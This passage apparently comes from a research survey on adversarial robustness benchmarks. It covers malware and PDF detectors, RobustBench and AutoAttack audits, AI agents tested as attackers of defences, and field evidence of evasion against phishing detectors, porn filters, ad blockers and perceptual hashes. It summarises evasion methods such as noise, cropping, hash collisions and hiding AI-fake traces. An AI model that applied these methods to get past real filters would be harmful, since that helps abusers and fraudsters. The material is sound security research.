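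The two measures do not explain why botnet detectors gained full protection and text classifiers only a little, since the directions are about equally similar in both and the sizes match better for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues used other evidence to explain the difference. In the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a detector that stops relying on that feature resists both attacks. In text, the word substitutions were more varied than the character edits, with a spread 72% higher for positive film reviews, and they exposed weaknesses that the character edits missed. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted it to three tasks after seeing the results.

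### Features that an attacker has to keep

Feature-space training works better when the simulated attacker cannot change the features a real attacker needs. Tong, Li and colleagues showed this for malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). Many such files carry a script that does the damage. They tested the detectors SL2013 and its successor Hidost, which classify a file by how its parts connect, and PDFRate, which uses the file's content and details such as its size and author.

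Their simulated attacker starts from the features x_M of a malicious file and looks for the feature vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ × ‖x − x_M‖₂²,

where f(x) is the detector's suspicion and λ is the price of change. This attacker pays for distance in L2 but has no fixed budget. The realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of an actual PDF and runs the result to check that it is still malicious. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a version that the detector would miss.

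| Detector | Undefended | Trained in feature space | Trained in feature space, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malware, such as the link that makes a PDF run its script on opening. Tong and colleagues found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 among Hidost's 961. If the simulated attacker is allowed to delete them, some of the vectors it produces describe harmless files, which are then labeled malicious in training. The same problem occurs with images when an Lp ball is large enough to include pictures with a different true label.

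An SL2013 detector that used only the 8 conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files even at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless ones.

Feature-space training also protected against more kinds of attack than training on EvadeML did. MalGAN, an attack that adds features to malicious files to make them look harmless, defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors on every file, but it never defeated the detectors whose training had kept the conserved features fixed. A realistic attack may therefore be worse for training than an abstract one if it uses only a few ways to evade a detector.

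The training also led to more missed malware at settings that allow very few false alarms, which a working detector needs. Keeping the conserved features fixed reduced this effect. The choice of features mattered as much as the training. A version of PDFRate that recorded only whether each feature was zero resisted EvadeML on all 100 files without any defence.

Lp training helped much less against the physical attacks on image classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested, which used glasses and stickers, than it did in the PDF experiment.

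### Newer malware experiments

*REPLICANT* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences against evasion that have consistently proved robust in tests. Recent experiments give conflicting evidence about which attacks to train on.

The experiment closest to an image benchmark is in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* by Li, Akil and Bertino (2026). Their detector turns each Windows program into a picture and classifies it with a network first trained on ImageNet. They trained versions of it on L∞ attacks with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, then tested them against MalGuise, which reroutes a program's function calls and inserts instructions that have no effect, so the program still works. The table shows how often each attack got previously detected malware past the detector, averaged over five months of data and three settings for false alarms.

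| Training | Success of L∞ attack at 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| L∞ at 8/255, most robust version | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

The 10.2% may not be a real gain, because MalGuise's success varied by several points from month to month, and four of the other five L∞-trained versions did worse than the undefended detector. Li and colleagues concluded that robustness did not carry over in either direction. However, MalGuise rarely succeeded even against the undefended detector, which left little room for improvement. It had succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector.

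The undefended detector failed under every L∞ attack but stopped 87% of the realistic attacks made with MalGuise. MalGuise uses only the detector's score and tries a limited number of edits, so a stronger realistic attack might succeed more often.

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, reached a more favourable result for unrealistic training on Android malware. They used two feature-space attacks, PGD and JSMA, with an L0 budget that limited how many features each could change. The realistic attacks were PK-Greedy (the code-copying attack from Pierazzi and colleagues) and EvadeDroid. The table gives robust accuracy for two kinds of classifier that use DREBIN's features.

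| Trained on | Neural network, against PK-Greedy | Neural network, against EvadeDroid | Linear classifier, against PK-Greedy | Linear classifier, against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.6% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0.6% |

Training the neural network on PK-Greedy gave the best protection against PK-Greedy but almost none against EvadeDroid, while training on JSMA protected it fairly well against both. For the linear classifier, training on JSMA did not help. Training on PGD worked best, but it lowered the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1% to 72.6%.

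PGD usually produces more confident mistakes than JSMA, so it would be the stronger attack on a benchmark. Yet training on JSMA protected better against the realistic attacks than training on PGD in 120 of 240 comparisons on one dataset, which covered different classifiers, features and budgets. Bostani and colleagues also limited the realistic attacks to the same number of feature changes as the training attacks. For the experiment in the table, they chose the limit at which the realistic attacks succeeded most often, but a real malware writer has no such limit.

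### When an Lp attack is a useful stand-in

An Lp attack is informative about a realistic one when it exploits the same weaknesses, changes the features by about as much, and preserves the features the attacker needs. A developer cannot check these conditions from the Lp score. Measuring the direction and size of the changes takes at least a few realistic examples, and identifying which features the attacker must preserve takes knowledge of how the malware works. Lp training can therefore save computing time, but someone still has to study the real attacks. Whether an Lp attack is informative also depends on the classifier, as the reversal between PGD and JSMA shows.

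These experiments are only indirect evidence about image leaderboards. An L2 budget of 12 on traffic features has no equivalent in pixels, and several of the detectors were linear classifiers, random forests or other models that never appear on RobustBench. Many of the failures also occurred because feature-space attacks produced vectors that no real object could have, which doesn't happen with edited image files.

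Most of the studies also compared training methods, whereas a leaderboard ranks models by score. The six L∞-trained detectors from Li and colleagues allow a rough comparison of scores. The L∞ attack at 8/255 succeeded 12.1% of the time against the most robust detector and 99.9% of the time against the least robust, but MalGuise's success rate varied by less than five percentage points across all six.

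## Audits of the leaderboard scores

RobustBench scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks are probably close to correct, because stronger attacks usually lower them by only a few tenths of a percentage point. For models with unusual components, the error can still exceed the improvement the developers reported. Before 2020, developers chose the attacks for testing their own defences, and much larger errors were common.

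### How published defences failed

In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that offered defences against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They reduced the accuracy of six to about 0% and partly broke a seventh.

These seven defences had obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient no longer pointed towards adversarial examples even though they still existed. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, but larger changes within the budget can still fool the classifier. An attacker can find these changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding step left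 its input unchanged, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

In a talk about the work, Athalye and colleagues recommended two simple checks for this fault. An attack that takes many steps should never do worse than one that takes a single step, and an attacker with an unlimited budget should bring accuracy down to 0%. If either check fails, the attack is faulty and the score does not measure robustness.

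By 2020, developers routinely tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen recent defences whose developers had tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

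AutoAttack, which appeared the same year, is fully automatic. RobustBench's entry rules make automatic evaluation workable by excluding most of the model types that Athalye and colleagues had found to obfuscate gradients. Croce and colleagues hoped that attacks from outsiders would stop developers from fitting new defences to AutoAttack.

### The errors that remain

MeanSparse, an addition to trained networks, shows how AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which blocks both small changes and gradients. On CIFAR-100, adding it to the leading network raised the AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%. RobustBench also lists a score of 42.25% against AutoAttack's two gradient attacks combined with BPDA, slightly below the best known figure of 42.66% for the network without MeanSparse. The two-point gain was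 therefore a measurement error. On CIFAR-10, an adaptive attack also put MeanSparse below the network it modifies.

Such large corrections are rare on the list. Only four of its 38 CIFAR-100 entries have a best known score below their AutoAttack score, and for three of those the difference is at most 0.11 points. This could mean that AutoAttack's scores are nearly always accurate, or that few people have tried other attacks.

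*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* favours the first explanation. Its attack repeatedly lets the altered picture leave the ball for a few steps and then pulls it back, which helps the search when it gets stuck. Only pictures inside the ball count as successes. The attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, using about one thirty-eighth as many forward passes. But the top CIFAR-10 score fell only from 73.71% to 73.59%, and the largest drop among the 50 models in the published table was 0.71 points.

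These small differences are consistent. On one network, the new attack succeeded on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack still missed 10 of them in every one of 100 further runs with different random starts. The differences can also change the order of models with similar scores. One CIFAR-10 model led another by 0.33 points under AutoAttack but trailed it by 0.20 under the new attack. A lead of a few tenths of a point on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

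AutoAttack measures robustness less accurately in L2 than in L∞. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a network, and tested 30 defended models on 1,000 images each. At the standard L∞ budgets, their combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 13 models and slightly weaker on the rest. At the standard L2 budgets, it was at least as strong on 29, and it lowered one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. But the scores of the CIFAR-10 networks trained only on L2 attacks hardly changed, so the finding has little effect on the L2 leaderboard, which ranks such networks.

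Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking models at a single budget. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved five or more places. That count overstates the problem for RobustBench, because their set mixed networks trained for four different norms. In L∞, they saw only one pair of models change places above the standard budget. Changing the norm mattered more. The best CIFAR-10 model in L∞ fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms they tested.

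Scores that developers compute themselves are open to a more basic error, since the same attack can be strong or weak depending on who programmed it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks and rated each by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved, across all budgets. APGD, the improved version of PGD inside AutoAttack, rated 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The maintainers of RobustBench avoid this problem by running one version of AutoAttack on every entry, but a developer who used the weaker library could report a much higher robustness score without intending to mislead.

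### AI agents as auditors

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later attacks had broken more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences by 2025. Experts can check only so many defences, so the paper tests whether AI agents could do the work.

One audit searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 that described clearly different defences and came with code. The code from only 46 of them ran after a few hours of work on each. Most of the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the robustness claimed in much of the published literature.

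The 46 papers yielded 51 working defences. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to return altered images within the usual L∞ budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean, simple course exercises.

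Most failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. The better agent got 31 of the 51 models running in a usable form, obtained a gradient from 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

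An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore no evidence that the defence is robust. The result is also an outdated measure of what agents can do, because coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If newer agents are reliable, they could write a separate attack for every leaderboard entry, which would remove the main reason for relying on a fixed attack. This would be consistent with the position of Tramèr and colleagues, who objected to using one procedure on every defence. The 51 defences are also a poor sample of RobustBench, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately left out most variants of adversarial training, the method behind nearly all of the leading entries.

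### What the ranking leaves out

Clean accuracy does not affect a model's rank on RobustBench, which matters on CIFAR-100. The third-ranked entry, MixedNUTS, combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one. It has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, against 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading network. If a share q of inputs are attacks within the budget, the two are equally accurate when

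75.22 × (1 − q) + 42.66 × q = 83.08 × (1 − q) + 41.80 × q,

which gives q of about 90%. Unless at least nine inputs in ten are attacks, the third-ranked model makes fewer mistakes than the first.

Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy among models on four RobustBench lists. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and then, for the ten most robust models on each list, against the best ordinary model for that dataset.

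| List | Models | Loss against a similar ordinary network | Loss of the ten most robust against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 at 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ at 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞ at 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ at 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 21.2 |

At the same budget, robustness lowers accuracy more than twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, so the top CIFAR-10 network's small loss, about one point, is a poor guide to harder tasks. The test set attack, which submits unmodified images until one is misclassified, succeeds after about four tries on average against the leading CIFAR-100 defense and about 26 against the best ordinary model, which has an accuracy of 96.08%.

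The sizes of these losses are uncertain. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network with the same design and used a related design instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points, but that figure is based on ten models.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many of the points in a ball are misclassified. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured the probability that a random change within the ball leaves the answer correct. In most cases, adversarial training improved this probability more than methods designed to improve it, although those methods kept a higher clean accuracy. This supports the testbed reading, because training against the worst case also made failures under random changes rarer.

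### Whether the attacked pictures are easy to detect

Some critics think that AutoAttack is too strong to be realistic. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a working system could simply spot its pictures and reject them. Their detector converts a picture into frequencies, which separate fine patterns from broad ones, and a random forest then judges whether someone has tampered with it. They define an attack's success under detection as

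success under detection = share of pictures that fool the classifier × share of those that the detector misses.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a detector whose only input is the images. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are older attacks that search for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it.

| Attack | Success without a detector | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|
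| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |

AutoAttack also became easier to detect as pictures got larger. The detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's pictures on a version of ImageNet with pictures 32 pixels wide, and 4.3% at 64 pixels. Attacks that minimise the change to a picture did not become easier to detect in this way. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that scores on small pictures may not apply to practical vision systems, and that such a strong benchmark could hold back useful defences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, repeats the objection as one reason for using weaker attacks. Its other reason is that AutoAttack reduces nearly every undefended model to less than 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare.

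The experiment shows that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect, but it doesn't show that the classifier was safer than its score suggested. The benchmark gives no credit for using less than the full budget, so there is no reason to make AutoAttack harder to detect. The classifier's robust accuracy of zero was correct, because the same undefended network also failed on every picture under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and the detector did about as well as guessing on those.

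Real attackers would also adapt to a detector once they knew about it, whereas none of the attacks in the experiment were designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) presents an attack designed to evade detectors. The detector also raises false alarms. Its results on AutoAttack imply that about 7% of the pictures it flagged were unaltered, and that share would be far higher in a system where attacks are rare.

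The objection may be stronger for defended networks, which Lorenz and colleagues did not test. Fooling a defended network usually takes a larger change to the input, which makes the attack harder to hide. A robust network combined with a detector might therefore be harder to attack than either alone, but RobustBench does not measure such combinations.

### The ceiling near 90%

Even a perfect audit would leave a problem with the highest possible scores, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded this while estimating how much the CIFAR-10 score could rise with more computation.

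They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss of each network on attacked pictures:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding pictures shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become. In their main version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. With unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

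Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extends to hundreds of millions of times more computation than any measured run used. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same kind of training. Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed, and a different design might have a different E.

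To find out whether the limit had another cause, they examined the 2,629 test pictures that their network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people also labelled the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If the people and GPT-4 had labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, the people's average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

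Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked picture valid if at least two of four raters chose the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another category. The remaining invalid pictures showed nothing clear.

The study is small, and its three raters were colleagues who knew the subject. Nobody labelled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. The 90.46% is also not a human robust accuracy, because AutoAttack optimised the pictures to fool a network, and an attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. The close match with the predicted plateau could be partly luck, given so few raters and so long an extrapolation. There is better evidence that invalid pictures exist. Bartoldson and colleagues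 cite earlier research in which small L2 changes to high-resolution pictures also fooled people, and did so more easily when the attacked network was robust. Invalid pictures may therefore become more common as defences improve.

The 727 pictures show roughly what a score above the ceiling would mean. Each lies in the ball around a different test picture, so a classifier that never gave any of them its original label could score at most 92.73%. To reach 95%, it would have to keep the original label on at least 227. Some of those could be lucky guesses on unclear pictures, but above about 97.2% it would have to contradict most human raters on at least some pictures in which they saw another object. A measured score that high would mean either that the classifier is insensitive to real changes, like the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, or that the attack missed inputs that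 the classifier gets wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the test. On the remaining 9,273, their network scores 79.49% and the people score 96.46%, which leaves a large gap that better defences could close. But their network had got all 727 removed pictures wrong, so removing them was bound to raise its score. Comparing it fairly with other networks would require people to inspect the attacks on each one, and the benchmark would lose the automatic scoring that made it popular.

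### Whether robustness scores follow general capability

A benchmark can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn that if a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, developers can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They test for this by calculating the correlation between models' capability and safety rankings. For language models, they measure capability with a single score that summarises results on a dozen benchmarks, and for image classifiers they use ImageNet accuracy.

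Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with capabilities below 40% as low. Two benchmarks of how well language models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1%, about as high as those between different capability benchmarks, which averaged 67.5%. They found that intuition is a bad guide to which safety benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities. They also cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

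On Lp benchmarks, whether robustness rises with capability depends on which models are compared. Across all image classifiers it does not, because ordinary networks have the highest clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of about zero. Among defended models, the two rise together. The 38 CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench show a rank correlation of about 80% between clean accuracy and best known robust accuracy. Part of this correlation is automatic, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Larger networks and more training images improve both kinds of accuracy and probably explain much of the rest. A developer who wants to show that a new defence works therefore has to compare it with an older one at the same network size and with the same training data, a comparison that leaderboard position alone does not provide.

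## What attackers of deployed systems do

People who try to get past deployed image classifiers mostly make visible changes, such as blurring a logo or covering part of a picture. These changes usually fall far outside the 8/255 budget. The evidence comes from a phishing detector's logs, images collected from social media and surveys of practitioners. It could miss a subtle attack that worked perfectly, but it is the most direct evidence available of what attackers choose to do.

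### Phishing pages and spam

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise company logos in a screenshot. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these and stopped after finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other pages they reviewed, such as those with a company's new logo, were unlike the detector's training data.

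The table shows how the 100 pages tried to evade the detector. Some pages used several methods.

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
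| Masking | 3 |

None of these methods requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove from a finished image whether its maker computed the change or guessed it. A bigger limitation is that analysts saw only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A strong adversarial attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so that page would not have been among the 9,174.

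The paper also describes how Facebook blocks spam. To post a forbidden picture, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the picture, using classifiers like those that researchers usually attack. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which layer caught them, and they may get different responses to the same post. Submitting thousands of trial pictures would probably trigger the check for automation. A more robust picture classifier would therefore help only against spammers who got past the other three layers.

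Even attackers who have to keep a page looking the same may be able to evade detection without changing any pixels. In a 2021 contest, entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by editing the pages' code without changing how they looked in a browser. The detectors returned a score for each attempt, and four teams got all ten pages past all seven. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and relied on detailed knowledge of web code. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, apparently with automated tools.

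Researchers often judge how much effort an attack takes by counting its queries. In the contest, however, the third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished after 12 days, while the winners took 42 days. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, because they waited to see their rivals' results. Still, the contest shows that the attack with the fewest queries need not take the least time or skill.

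### Altered images on social media

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched directly for near-invisible attacks in real use. They collected about four million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban sexual content, and looked for altered sexual images advertising apps, websites and other products. Their tool selected images that contained text or a QR code, located any people in them and classified each person separately, which reduced the effect of alterations elsewhere in the image. It kept an image only if at least one of four widely used filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, had missed it.

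The search found 4,353 such images. The table shows how advertisers had altered them. Many images had more than one alteration, and 816 had at least three.

| Alteration | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid pictures | 1.0% |

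Noise is the alteration most like an Lp attack, but it was plainly visible. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced the noise on ordinary sexual images, their weakest setting had a variance of 0.083. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, that is a typical change of about 0.29 per pixel value, nine times the 8/255 budget.

With these crude methods, 35.6% of the images got past all four filters, and no single filter caught more than 39.7%. The filters would do better on sexual images in general, because the collection left out every picture that all four had caught. The advertisers also relied on quantity. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were differently altered versions of one picture.

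Yuan and colleagues then searched for images that looked almost unaltered but evaded all four filters, and found none. To check that their tool could have detected such images, they made 200 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the change as small as possible. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, while the tool flagged 196.

This is good evidence that advertisers on these platforms did not widely use subtle attacks. It is not conclusive, because the search counted only images that evaded all four filters, and an attack computed against one filter might not fool the other three. The advertisers also had little reason to be subtle, since customers can still see what a noisy picture advertises.

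### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build and protect machine-learning systems give a wider view, but they are better evidence of priorities and access than of attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations named data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six named theft of the model. Only two named adversarial examples, and none named adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published counts add up to 29, so at least one is wrong.) One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

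The low ranking is weak evidence that adversarial examples are harmless. Only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues also suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no products such as cars or drones.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only three described evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. One case involved job seekers who gamed a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Nine more replies were too vague to classify, so there may have been other cases. In answer to a later question,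 one practitioner described evasion by trial and error, which requires no gradient. Users tried different comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and then shared the results.

Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant to them most often said that attackers could not access the model's inputs. Others said that the attack did not apply to their product or that nobody would have a motive to carry it out.

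A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), tested the claim about access by asking 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access that a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% gave them enough for attacks that don't require the model's weights. The table shows how many inputs an outsider could submit.

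| Inputs allowed | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack tries up to 5,000 versions of each picture. At most 24.1% of these practitioners said they would allow that many. The benchmark therefore gives its attacker more access than outsiders have to most of these systems.

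The other systems can still be vulnerable to computed attacks. Of the practitioners, 48.1% adapted third-party models with further training. If the original model is public, an attacker can prepare a transfer attack on it and may need only one submission to the real system. Grosse and colleagues note that their figures cover only the forms of access that practitioners know about, so the real exposure may be greater.

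Newer surveys add little evidence about whether industry priorities have changed since 2020. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about such attacks, but it surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference.

### Attackers who benefit from small changes

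Websites and advertising networks that want to evade ad blockers are the closest real match to the benchmark's attacker. Ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance run on the user's computer, so anyone can download the classifier and compute gradients on it. An advertising network must also deliver particular advertisements without spoiling the page for readers. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) argue in *AdVersarial* that the usual adversarial-example setting suits this case perfectly, contrary to Gilmer and colleagues' view that it rarely matches a real threat.

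Researchers fooled all seven visual ad detectors they tested. Three were neural networks that examined separate parts of a page, and changes of between 2/255 and 4/255 fooled them every time. Another network examined a screenshot of the whole page. To fool it, they computed a single pattern, also limited to 4/255, that an advertising network could add to all its advertisements on the BBC's website. The pattern worked at least 95% of the time. Robust accuracy at 8/255 would be a relevant measure for these networks, and a low score would reveal a real weakness.

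A high score on an Lp-ball benchmark would still not be enough to make a detector secure. One of the simpler ad detectors looks for the small logo that marks many online advertisements. It shrinks each image to a fixed size, records one bit per pixel for whether the pixel is brighter than average, and counts how many bits differ from the genuine logo's. Faint noise hardly affects this method, but adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo defeated it every time without changing how the page looked.

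Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on images themselves, but the attacks they saw in actual use were on the page's code. Facebook kept changing the code behind its "Sponsored" label so that ad blockers could not find the word but readers could still see it. This fails against a blocker that judges the page as displayed. If more blockers worked that way, websites would have a stronger reason to make small changes to images.

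Online services find known images of child abuse using perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that are similar for similar pictures. A service compares the hash of each upload with a list of hashes of known images. Someone sharing a listed image has to preserve its content, so they cannot submit a different image, as in the test set attack. But recipients may accept a border, a crop or visible noise, so this attacker does not need to keep changes within 8/255.

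Small changes would be more useful to someone who wanted to incriminate another person. That attacker could alter a harmless picture until its hash matched a listed one, then get the victim to share it. The picture would still have to look harmless, but the attacker could choose the starting picture. Researchers have demonstrated computed attacks on perceptual hashes, but there is little public evidence about whether offenders use them.

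Small changes also suit people who pass off AI-generated pictures as photographs, for example in fake profiles or false news reports. Some detectors rely on statistical traces too faint for viewers to see, and an equally faint change can hide them. Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid demonstrated this in 2020 by flipping the lowest bit of pixel values, a change of 1/255. The attack reduced how often their target detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture from about 95% of the time to almost never.

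This attacker therefore needs less than the standard budget, but is not limited to it. Viewers have no original to compare the fake with, so larger changes can also go unnoticed. As Goodfellow pointed out, the attacker can also generate new pictures until one passes. Attacks in use would be hard to confirm, because ordinary compression and resizing can also weaken the traces that detectors look for. A fake that passes a detector may simply have been through several messaging apps.

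*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) demonstrates that slightly altered images can get past the filters of deployed commercial image generators.

### Attacks that incident records miss

Public records of AI failures contain few adversarial examples. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". But the database depends on journalists, users and researchers to notice failures and report them. A successful subtle attack might never be reported, because the input and the answer would both look ordinary to the operator. The database also covers much more than attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that it includes discrimination and misinformation.

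Other collections can make attacks look more common than they are. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, presents some case studies as real-world attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews these and other well-known examples and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, occasionally against working products. Such cases prove that an attack is possible but don't show that any criminal wants to use it.

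Academic experiments provide little evidence about how attackers target deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning security published at leading conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and 5% used data on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

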